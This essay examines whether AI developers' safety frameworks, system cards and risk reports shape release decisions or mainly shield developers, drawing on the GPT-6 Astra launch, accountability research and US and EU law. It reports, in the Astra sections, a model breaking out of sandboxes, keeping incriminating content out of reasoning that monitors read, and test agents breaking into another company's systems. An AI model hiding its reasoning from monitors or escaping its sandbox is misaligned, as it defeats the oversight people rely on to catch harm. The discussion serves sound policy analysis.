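# Do AI developers' risk reviews improve decisions or mainly protect the developer?

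## Which risk documents do AI developers produce, and what could they be for?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They then publish documents describing what they found and how they responded. These documents could help a company decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and could also give it a record to point to if the model later causes harm. Critics and defenders of the documents disagree mainly about how much they serve each purpose.

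### One model, from training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, has an unusually full set of risk documents. The earliest, OpenAI's public *Preparedness Framework* (2025), predates the model. It is a safety framework, which is a developer's standing policy on how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do at given levels of risk. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people are killed or badly hurt, or if economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

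It centers on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that oblige the developer to add safeguards or hold a model back. For cyberattacks, OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model counts as High if it removes a bottleneck that now limits attackers, for instance by running a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI wrote that it would "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough.

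OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a model, each with a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. They put the results into an internal Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group weighs the scores, the quality of the tests and any other evidence. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks on the model by outside experts. If the model has crossed the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Employees may ask for a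 summary of the results and the recommendation. OpenAI publishes only a selection of this information, which it may redact.

OpenAI made some of this public before it launched Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed the model as Critical, the first OpenAI model to get that label. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of the sandbox of a hardened web browser and had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to take full control of it. In another test, built from 20 recent flaws in a browser component, it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

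In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards, which it now considered sufficient. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two days later, OpenAI published the system card, the report that a developer releases with a particular model, giving its test results, known risks and safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contained mostly good news, but it also reported that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there. This matters because OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI also published a short *Safety overview* (2026) for people who would not read the full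 card.

A system card can change after launch, so someone who reads it months later may not see the version the company first published. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. Later that month, it corrected some results on health questions because it had set up the test incorrectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also includes corrections made two days after it was first published.

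Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also produces risk reports, in which it argues how large the risks from its models are, given its safeguards. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), requires one every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available at the time, plus internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and Anthropic must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. In-house experts write the draft and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve the report and decide what to do with the models in light of it.

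The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company, normally see the report only after that. The exception is when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Both must then approve. At least 200 employees get the full text, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report both covers a model able to automate AI research and has redactions that remove information readers need to judge its conclusions. The trust can also ask for an outside review at any time.

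Risk reports can contain much that a system card would not. Anthropic's second, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. In it, the company disclosed that it had left its bioweapon filters off for contractors for eleven months, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) admitted to having wrongly doubted such reports at first, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it had no duty to disclose. Mowshowitz added that this holds only if the company was not silently leaving out the worst.

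Developers write the last type, the incident report, only if something goes wrong. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff judge how serious the event is, investigate it, and work out whether the law requires the company to report it. If it does, they send their findings to the authorities.

That document is a statutory framework, a newer type of safety framework that a company publishes to meet a legal duty. OpenAI's covers the rules of California and the European Union. It has much in common with the Preparedness Framework, including nearly identical wording for the most dangerous level of cyber ability. However, OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the statutory framework, while the Safety Advisory Group oversees the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI also prepares a model report for regulatory purposes, separate from the system card.

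### How the documents came about

In 2023, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of safety frameworks. Anthropic became the first company to publish one that September, and OpenAI followed in December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks, and four more have since joined them.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues found that the number of companies with a safety framework more than doubled during 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). METR counted twelve such companies in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). Only nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that would oblige the company to act. Nine state conditions under which the company would stop a release, and eight state conditions under which it would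 stop developing a model.

All of these companies first adopted their frameworks voluntarily. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary, but noted that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. California's rules took effect in January 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union, so these laws partly require what some developers had already promised to do. The voluntary frameworks have kept changing, and Anthropic's has been through nine versions since 2023.

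### Two functions

Suppose an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. Under outcome accountability, people judge the developer's decision to release the model by its result. They would call the release a mistake and hold the developer responsible because the hospital lost its systems. Under process accountability, they judge how the developer made the decision, based on whether it ran sensible tests, listened to its advisers and fixed the weaknesses it found. The two verdicts can differ because the outcome also depends on luck.

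Risk documents are mostly evidence about process, such as who tested what, who reviewed the results and who approved the release. Some of the checks on them also cover process. Anthropic has promised to hire an outside party about once a year to examine whether it followed its policy, and says this review will concern "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

A risk review can serve two functions. Its decision function is the extent to which a different finding would have changed the decision. Its defensive function is the extent to which the review reduces the blame or legal liability its author would face if harm occurred.

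The decision function of a risk review is hard to see from outside. Suppose two firms each test a model for help with biological weapons, find that it gives little, release it, and publish identical system cards. The first firm would have stopped the launch if the result had been bad. The second had already promised customers a release date and would have launched whatever the tests showed. Only the first firm's review had a decision function, but everything the public can observe is the same for both.

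The same test can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

decision function = P(firm holds back | bad finding) − P(firm holds back | good finding)

As an invented example, suppose the first firm would hold back nine times in ten after a bad finding and one time in ten after a good one, while the second would hold back one time in ten either way. The difference is 0.8 for the first firm and zero for the second. "Holding back" should include cancelling a launch, delaying the model, adding a safeguard or limiting who can use it, as long as the finding caused the firm to do it.

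The quality of the tests matters as much as the firm's willingness to act on the results, because a review can change a decision only if a bad finding is possible. A firm might sincerely intend to stop after a bad result but use tests so easy that no model would ever fail them. It would score well on the formula, but its review would never change anything.

Astra is a more informative case than either imaginary firm, because the finding was bad. OpenAI paused some work, delayed parts of the release and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. An outsider would expect to see steps like these if the review were informing decisions. But this is OpenAI's own account, and nobody can observe what the company would have done after a milder result. The review also did not cause every delay. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some of its training to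 an earlier incident, in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The defensive function calls for a different comparison, between a firm that carried out the review and one that didn't, after the same harm. One would usually expect a firm with a thorough record to fare better than a firm with none, but a record can also make things worse if it shows that the firm knew of a danger and went ahead.

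A review can serve both functions, only one, or neither, because each depends on a different comparison. The cases in the table are imaginary.

| | Lowers the blame after harm | Does not lower the blame |
|---|---|---|
| A bad finding would change the decision | A firm delays a model after a bad test and repairs the fault. When the model causes some other harm, the firm can show a court how careful it was. | Engineers write a blunt memo that delays a launch. After a later accident, the victims' lawyers use the memo to prove that the firm knew of the danger. |
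| A bad finding would not change the decision | Managers settle the launch date before testing starts. The published results still show that the firm followed the normal procedure. | Staff fill a few pages with standard wording. No manager reads them, and no judge would give them any weight. |

Real reviews fall between these extremes, because both functions come in degrees. Even a single paragraph can serve both. In its statutory framework, OpenAI commits to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. A manager could use those conditions to decide when to withdraw a model, and a lawyer could cite them to show that the company had thought ahead.

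Knowing whether the people who write these documents are sincere would tell us little about whether the documents improve decisions, because the writers mostly don't make those decisions. A researcher at OpenAI can believe every word of a warning that the leadership then rejects. A lawyer who cares only about protecting the company can insist on an extra test that finds a fault serious enough to stop a launch.

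The companies' stated aims also do not show whether these documents improve decisions or mainly protect the developer. When Anthropic (2026) announced the 2026 rewrite of its policy, it wrote that it wanted more transparency and accountability in its decisions. OpenAI wrote its statutory framework partly to explain how it meets its legal obligations. Both companies may be honest about their aims, but readers still cannot tell what either one does when a test goes badly shortly before a launch.

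## When does having to justify a decision improve it?

An employee who writes up test results for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group knows that the group will ask for reasons, and that a regulator or a judge may read the same pages years later. Psychologists call this expectation of having to justify oneself "accountability" and have run hundreds of experiments on how it affects judgement. Typically, researchers give everyone the same problem, tell some people that they will have to explain their answer, and compare the groups. None of the experiments below took place at an AI company, so their results may not hold there.

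### The conditions for self-critical thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that having to justify a judgement sometimes reduces bias, sometimes increases it and sometimes has no effect. People are most likely to think hard and question themselves when several fairly demanding conditions are met.

Having to justify a decision improves it only if the people making it learn of this requirement before they form an opinion, because afterwards they have something to defend. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said they also need to feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

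Having to justify a decision improves it only if the people making it don't know what their audience thinks. If they know, the easiest course is to agree with the audience. Otherwise they have to imagine objections from several sides, some of which may turn out to be good.

The audience for a justification should care about accuracy and about how people reached their conclusion, and should not be hoping for a particular one. It should be reasonably well informed, because people don't prepare for objections that the audience could never think of. It also needs a legitimate reason for asking. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2017) gives the example of teachers who distrust the statistical models that rate them by their pupils' progress. Their distrust could stop the ratings from improving their teaching, even if the ratings are fair.

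### Defending a choice and pleasing the audience

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested two of these conditions, timing and the audience's views, together. They asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected their answers to stay anonymous, and the others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The researchers described this person as liberal or conservative, or gave no description. Some people in each group wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a set of scales, and the rest did so afterwards.

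The researchers then scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that the death penalty is barbaric would get a 1. Someone who felt that some crimes deserve it but worried about executing an innocent person would get a 3. Higher scores required people to work out how such considerations fit together.

| Whom participants expected to face | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a position | Average complexity, thoughts written after taking a position |
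|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| A person with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to talk with someone whose views were unknown raised the complexity score of people who had not yet taken a position and lowered it for people who had. The second group put their effort into finding reasons why they were right, which psychologists call defensive bolstering. People who had taken a position but expected no conversation thought in just as complex a way as people who had not taken one, so taking a position was not enough to cause bolstering.

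People also shifted their stated views towards those of the person they expected to talk to. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers are more liberal, people who expected no conversation averaged 4.80. Those expecting a liberal averaged 5.48 and those expecting a conservative 4.36, though only if they had written down their thoughts first. Such shifts can be temporary. Tetlock told Beck about "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's views and return to their own when it has gone.

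Everyone who expected a conversation knew about it before taking a position, but this did not help the people who took a position first and thought it through later. By the same logic, even if a developer's staff know months ahead that they will have to publish a system card, they still need to work through the evidence before the company settles on a launch.

These effects were modest, and even the most thoughtful group averaged only about 2 out of 7. A person can also weigh many considerations and still get the answer wrong. Some of Tetlock's earlier experiments measured errors more directly. Tetlock and colleagues report that accountable people in those experiments relied less on first impressions and were less overconfident when predicting how others would behave.

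Later results are mixed. In a thesis experiment, *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Those who had to answer for their ratings and knew that a supervisor had rated the interviewer badly gave harsher and less accurate ratings. The experiment found no gain in complex thinking among those who had to answer for their ratings without knowing the supervisor's view, although a gain was expected.

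Experiments with professionals are closer to a release review, and their results are also mixed. For *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, researchers gave regulators and students a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability made the regulators take more time, remember the facts better and avoid giving too much weight to what they had read last. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could also lead them to stress information acceptable to the people they answered to, even if other information was more accurate. A regulator's job is to judge a case, whereas the agency staff came from departments with their own interests, and a developer's release decision is likely to involve both kinds of people.

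A sceptical audience may not improve decisions once a project is under way. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment in which people were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

### Judging the process or the outcome

Risk documents are mostly evidence of how a developer reached its decision, so they suit process accountability better than outcome accountability. For a long time, most researchers who compared the two preferred process accountability, because they worried that people who expect to be judged on results become anxious and get no guidance on how to do better. In a 1996 study of how well people judge others' attitudes, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a batter.

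The best-known support came from research on throwing good money after bad. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways of making people respond to evidence that a project was failing. The three that worked best were judging people on their decision process, making bad outcomes less threatening, and setting a minimum target in advance that would trigger a change of policy if missed. Judging people on outcomes tended to make matters worse. A capability threshold resembles the minimum target, because the company decides before seeing any results which result will make it change course.

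The finding about process accountability has not held up well. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and records it as failed. The researchers followed the original materials as closely as they could, did not find the original effects, and then ran a second experiment with stronger accountability. They tested process and outcome accountability, so their result is not evidence against setting targets in advance. Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023, *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse*) also found in two experiments that neither kind of accountability changed how strongly people try to avoid losses.

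The type of task may be part of the explanation. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) covers three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability helped with simple tasks, in which each clue counts separately. It had no such advantage in complex tasks, in which the meaning of one clue depends on the others. Deciding whether a model is safe to release looks more like a complex task. For example, a model's skill at finding software flaws is more worrying if it can work for long periods without supervision, and less worrying if safeguards reliably block its misuse.

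*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine experiments with 1,080 participants and found a similar split. Across all nine, the two kinds of accountability led to about the same performance. But people did better under outcome accountability in complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), and better under process accountability in simple tasks, by 0.96.

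These figures deserve caution. Results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity. Two doctoral students in nursing rated how complex each task was, and they gave the lowest possible score to inventing new product ideas, which many people would find hard. The researchers also list the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for two unrelated experiments, which looks like a copying error.

One of the nine, a forecasting tournament, deserves more weight than the others. It ran for ten months in 2014 and 2015, and even the researchers didn't know the answers in advance. They asked 1,850 people up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory by a certain date. Everyone in the main comparison received the same training. The researchers then told one group that only its accuracy would count, another that only its forecasting process would count,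 and a third that both would count equally.

They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened:

Brier score = Σ (probability given to each possible answer − 1 if it happened, or 0 if it did not)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125.

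When the researchers averaged the forecasts within each group, the process group did worst. It scored 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.28 for the outcome group (lower is better), and its disadvantage grew over time. Among individual forecasters, the gap was much smaller, about 0.02.

The process group lost even though half of its score rewarded behaviour that had gone along with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the written explanations were. The process group's explanations were the most persuasive: readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of them, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group. When readers changed a forecast, it improved by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from. The process group therefore became more convincing than the outcome group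 without becoming more accurate. A well-argued risk report could mislead in the same way if readers take the quality of the argument as a sign that its authors are good at judging risk.

This does not mean that developers should answer only for outcomes. The forecasters got results on their predictions about three times a month, but a developer cannot learn this way about the catastrophes its safety framework is meant to prevent. Smaller outcomes do come often enough to learn from. For instance, a developer could predict in its report how long a safeguard will withstand outside attackers and publish the result later. The mixed group in the tournament worked under roughly this arrangement. Its members were about as accurate as the outcome group, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's.

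### How a release review compares

Timing is probably the weakest point of a release review. By the time staff run the final tests, the company has spent heavily on the model and may have told customers when to expect it. The people writing the report are then much like the participants who marked their position first and wrote down their thoughts later.

Having to justify a decision is more likely to improve it at the earlier stages. OpenAI sets its capability thresholds and the matching test scores in advance, when it has no result to defend. But its Safety Advisory Group can also weigh other evidence, which leaves room for bolstering an earlier position if a score comes back high. By contrast, Anthropic has already released many of the models in its risk reports, so an author who finds the risk of one too high would have to tell colleagues that they should not have released it.

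One remedy is to have some people start a project and others decide whether to continue it. Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found support for it under some conditions. AI developers have only partly done this, since OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations and Anthropic's chief executive has a say in both the risk report and the decision that follows.

The audience is harder to assess because a risk document has many readers. An outside expert or regulator who has not said what would be acceptable comes closest to the informed listener with unknown views. But the public versions are redacted, and Anthropic is required to use an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, which deals with organisations, warns that accountability can become a ritual if the people meant to monitor are unwilling or unable to do so.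 Few members of the public have the time or expertise to assess a long risk report. The Anthropic employees who receive the full text may be a better audience. Many know the subject and they are unlikely to agree on everything, though they all work for the company whose launch is at stake.

The people who write a risk review usually know the preferred answer too, which is the finding that would let the launch go ahead. They can resist the pressure to give it, and OpenAI did class Astra as Critical. Telling them that leaders want to hear bad news could also make the review less accurate. In the thesis experiment, raters who knew that the supervisor disapproved became harsher and less accurate. Leaders who want an accurate report may do better to keep their view to themselves until they have read it.

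The kind of process people have to answer for also matters. In the experiments that produced more careful thinking, people had to explain their reasoning and did not know what the listener wanted. Anthropic's yearly outside review only checks whether the company followed its own policy. People who will be judged only on whether they followed the steps are safest doing that and little else, because they can then say they did what was expected, whatever happens. The review would then do much to protect the developer, even if nobody meant to deceive anyone. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish two errors people can make when conditions change: sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. A safety team makes the first error if it only runs last year's tests on a model with new abilities.

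### From individuals to companies

About 83% of the experiments on accountability took place in laboratories and 73% used students, according to figures in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*. Companies differ from those settings in some ways that make the results hard to apply at all.

In the 1989 experiment, the researchers could read what people thought as well as the positions they took, but someone outside a company sees only the finished document. Staff may have argued frankly for weeks and then published a one-sided account, so defensive writing does not prove that the thinking behind it was defensive.

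A participant in an experiment also thinks and decides alone, whereas in a company different people often do the thinking and the deciding. If the executives who decide on a launch read only the summary of a report, a researcher may question every assumption in it without affecting their decision. Responsibility is also spread across more people. Gill and colleagues list four things that make people feel accountable: being watched, knowing that others can trace an action to them, expecting to give reasons, and expecting consequences. Publishing a report in the company's name may weaken the second, traceability, for most of the people who worked on it.

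The stakes are also far higher for developers, and it is unclear whether this makes them more or less likely to defend a bad decision. Participants defended their choice after only marking a few scales, so people who have spent a year building a model might defend it much harder. But participants lost nothing if they were wrong, whereas a developer that releases a dangerous model could face lawsuits or lose customers.

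Research on schools gives another reason for caution. Gill and colleagues note that behavioural studies found few benefits from outcome accountability, yet most field studies of high-stakes testing found improvements in at least some schools, grades or subjects. Many of the same schools also adapted to being measured by cutting back on untested subjects and spending more class time on test preparation, and in extreme cases teachers cheated.

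Developers have more freedom than those schools did. In a laboratory, the researcher decides who the audience is, when participants hear about it and what task they face. A developer sets its own launch date, designs many of its own tests and chooses most of the people who see the full results, so it has considerable control over whether the conditions for self-critical thinking are met. A law can remove some of these choices, for instance by requiring the developer to answer to a regulator it did not pick.

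## What does the law require, and how far does a written record protect a developer?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make developers answer to state officials for how they manage catastrophic risks, and the European Union has a similar system. These laws mostly require developers to write, disclose and follow their own safety rules, and none sets a limit on how much risk is acceptable.

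### What developers must write and publish

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside assessors and manages risks from models that only its own staff use.

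The law concerns only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. This excludes the death of a single user. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

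California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which can be in a system card, by the time it releases a new model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. The public cannot obtain the summaries sent to the office through a records request, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law.

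New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law closely, but requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and to report serious incidents sooner. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that legislators cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

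Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines the developer's internal controls and reports whether it has "substantially complied" with the law. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Such an audit could catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised, but it might not catch one that had promised too little. Suitable auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

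The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can show that it meets them by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the code. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply either way. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office its framework and a report on each model before release. The public gets only summaries, and only if publishing them would help people assess or reduce the risks.

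| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027, framework and audits in January 2028 | AI Act duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | Same as California | Same as California | Give it to the AI Office, follow it and review it yearly |
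| Major changes to the framework | Publish them with reasons within 30 days | Same as California | Same as California | Send them to the AI Office within five business days |
| Report on each model | Publish by the time of release | Same as California | Same as California | Send to the AI Office before release |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
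| Outside checks | Describe how the company uses outside assessors | Same as California | Independent audit every year | Outside experts evaluate the model, with some exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) |
| Who can seek these penalties | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
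| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and anything other laws require | Same as California | Same as California | Public summaries may omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Even for a developer that barely qualifies as large, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, though a developer could commit several violations. Members of the public cannot sue a developer under any of the three state laws for breaking its framework, but in California, safety employees can sue a developer that punishes them for reporting a catastrophic danger.

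SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A large developer may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". New York and Illinois have the same rule and exception.

The exception requires a statement to be both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a developer writes that its filters block nearly all requests for help with dangerous viruses, and the claim turns out to be wrong. If its staff had run sound tests and believed the results, the exception would probably apply. If a manager had hidden contrary results, the statement would not be in good faith. If everyone sincerely believed the claim but nobody had tested it, a court might well find it unreasonable.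 In each case, the company's own test records would be the obvious evidence.

### Developers write their own rules

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes quickly and the companies hold much of the expertise, so legislators trusted them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, rather than setting technical rules that might soon be out of date. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

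SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it sets its capability thresholds, but does not specify where to set them or require the developer to cancel a release if a model crosses one. The developer is liable only if it breaks its own rules. It can change those rules without the state's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

This arrangement favours vague promises. One developer might commit to delaying any model that fails a certain test until outside experts approve the safeguards, while another commits to "consider appropriate measures". If both then release a model that failed the test without consulting anyone, only the first has clearly broken its framework, although it made the more useful promise. New York's demand for detail may help, and Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail is necessary among the questions that California must settle as it puts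 SB 53 into practice.

Still, a developer that ignores its own policy now risks a penalty, whereas before 2026 it usually risked little more than embarrassment. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Safety staff can also now tell a manager who wants to skip a promised test that doing so would be illegal.

### Why keep two frameworks?

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary framework and one written to meet legal requirements. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic said it would use its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It would keep its Responsible Scaling Policy as a statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where this goes further than the law or differs from it. OpenAI likewise has a Frontier Governance Framework that covers its legal duties, and its older Preparedness Framework is voluntary.

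The split makes practical sense. A statutory framework has to cover the subjects legislators chose, and a company may want to try ideas that regulators haven't asked for. The company may also be more willing to make an ambitious promise in a document that does not expose it to a penalty for every lapse.

The split may also mislead the public. If a company puts its cautious wording in the statutory framework and its bolder promises in the voluntary one, people may wrongly assume that the law enforces the bolder promises. Anthropic argued that SB 53 prevents developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices later. That is true of the practices the law requires, but not of everything in Anthropic's voluntary policy.

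The voluntary documents can still fall under the law. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them. SB 53 also defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. An attorney general could argue that a voluntary policy fits this definition, whatever the company calls it.

### How a record helps or hurts in court

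Negligence law already covers much of the harm that AI could cause. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that everyone must take reasonable care to avoid injuring other people or damaging their property. Courts decide what was reasonable by looking at earlier cases, expert opinion, regulations and industry practice. A company that ignored standard precautions will struggle to defend itself, but following them does not guarantee that it will avoid liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug company lost barges in a storm after its tugs missed weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the company liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Courts also usually treat obeying regulations as necessary but not sufficient,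 unless legislators have decided otherwise.

A written record can help a developer show what it knew at the time, which options it considered and why it made its choice. After a disaster, this might persuade jurors that a danger that now looks obvious was hard to see beforehand. If someone used GPT-6 Astra in a cyberattack, OpenAI could point to the delays in its release and to the 91.5% of trick prompts that the model refused.

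The victim's lawyers could use the same figure to argue that OpenAI knew 8.5% of those prompts got through and released the model anyway. Courts often reject a claim if the defendant could not have foreseen the harm, especially when a third party misused the product. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect this defence to be harder for AI companies, because many have publicly acknowledged that serious misuse is possible. Publishing a list of threats also makes it harder for a developer to call any of them unforeseeable.

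A detailed risk report could even supply the numbers for a negligence claim. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that someone is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. As an invented example, suppose a $2 million filter would remove a 1% chance of $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so leaving out the filter would be negligent. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, and nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe so neatly. But a developer that estimates the risk in one document and the cost of a safeguard in another has done much of the plaintiff's work.

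Evidence that a company knew of a danger and failed to act on it can also increase the damages it has to pay. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company*, a California case about a car whose fuel tank caught fire after a collision, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, meant to punish the defendant. The judge cut this to $3.5 million. An appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981, citing evidence that Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness and that its managers had gone ahead without inexpensive fixes.

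Evidence of care counts for less under strict liability, where a defendant may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts could apply strict liability to AI by treating it as a product or as an abnormally dangerous activity, though they note that courts are reluctant to extend the second category. Product liability rules also vary between states, and some resemble negligence.

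Redactions protect a developer less in court than in public. A judge can order a developer to hand over relevant documents, and all three state laws require developers to keep the unredacted information for five years.

### Lawsuits that use safety testing as evidence

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) makes seven claims, including negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week to launch ahead of Google.

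The Raines also use one of OpenAI's system cards against it. They allege that GPT-4o responded correctly to every request for self-harm instructions when OpenAI tested it with one question at a time. OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations, which are closer to how Adam used it, and reported in the GPT-5 system card that the model's score had fallen to 73.5%. If the Raines are right, the original test was too easy to reveal the danger, and its favourable result gave OpenAI little reason to change its plans.

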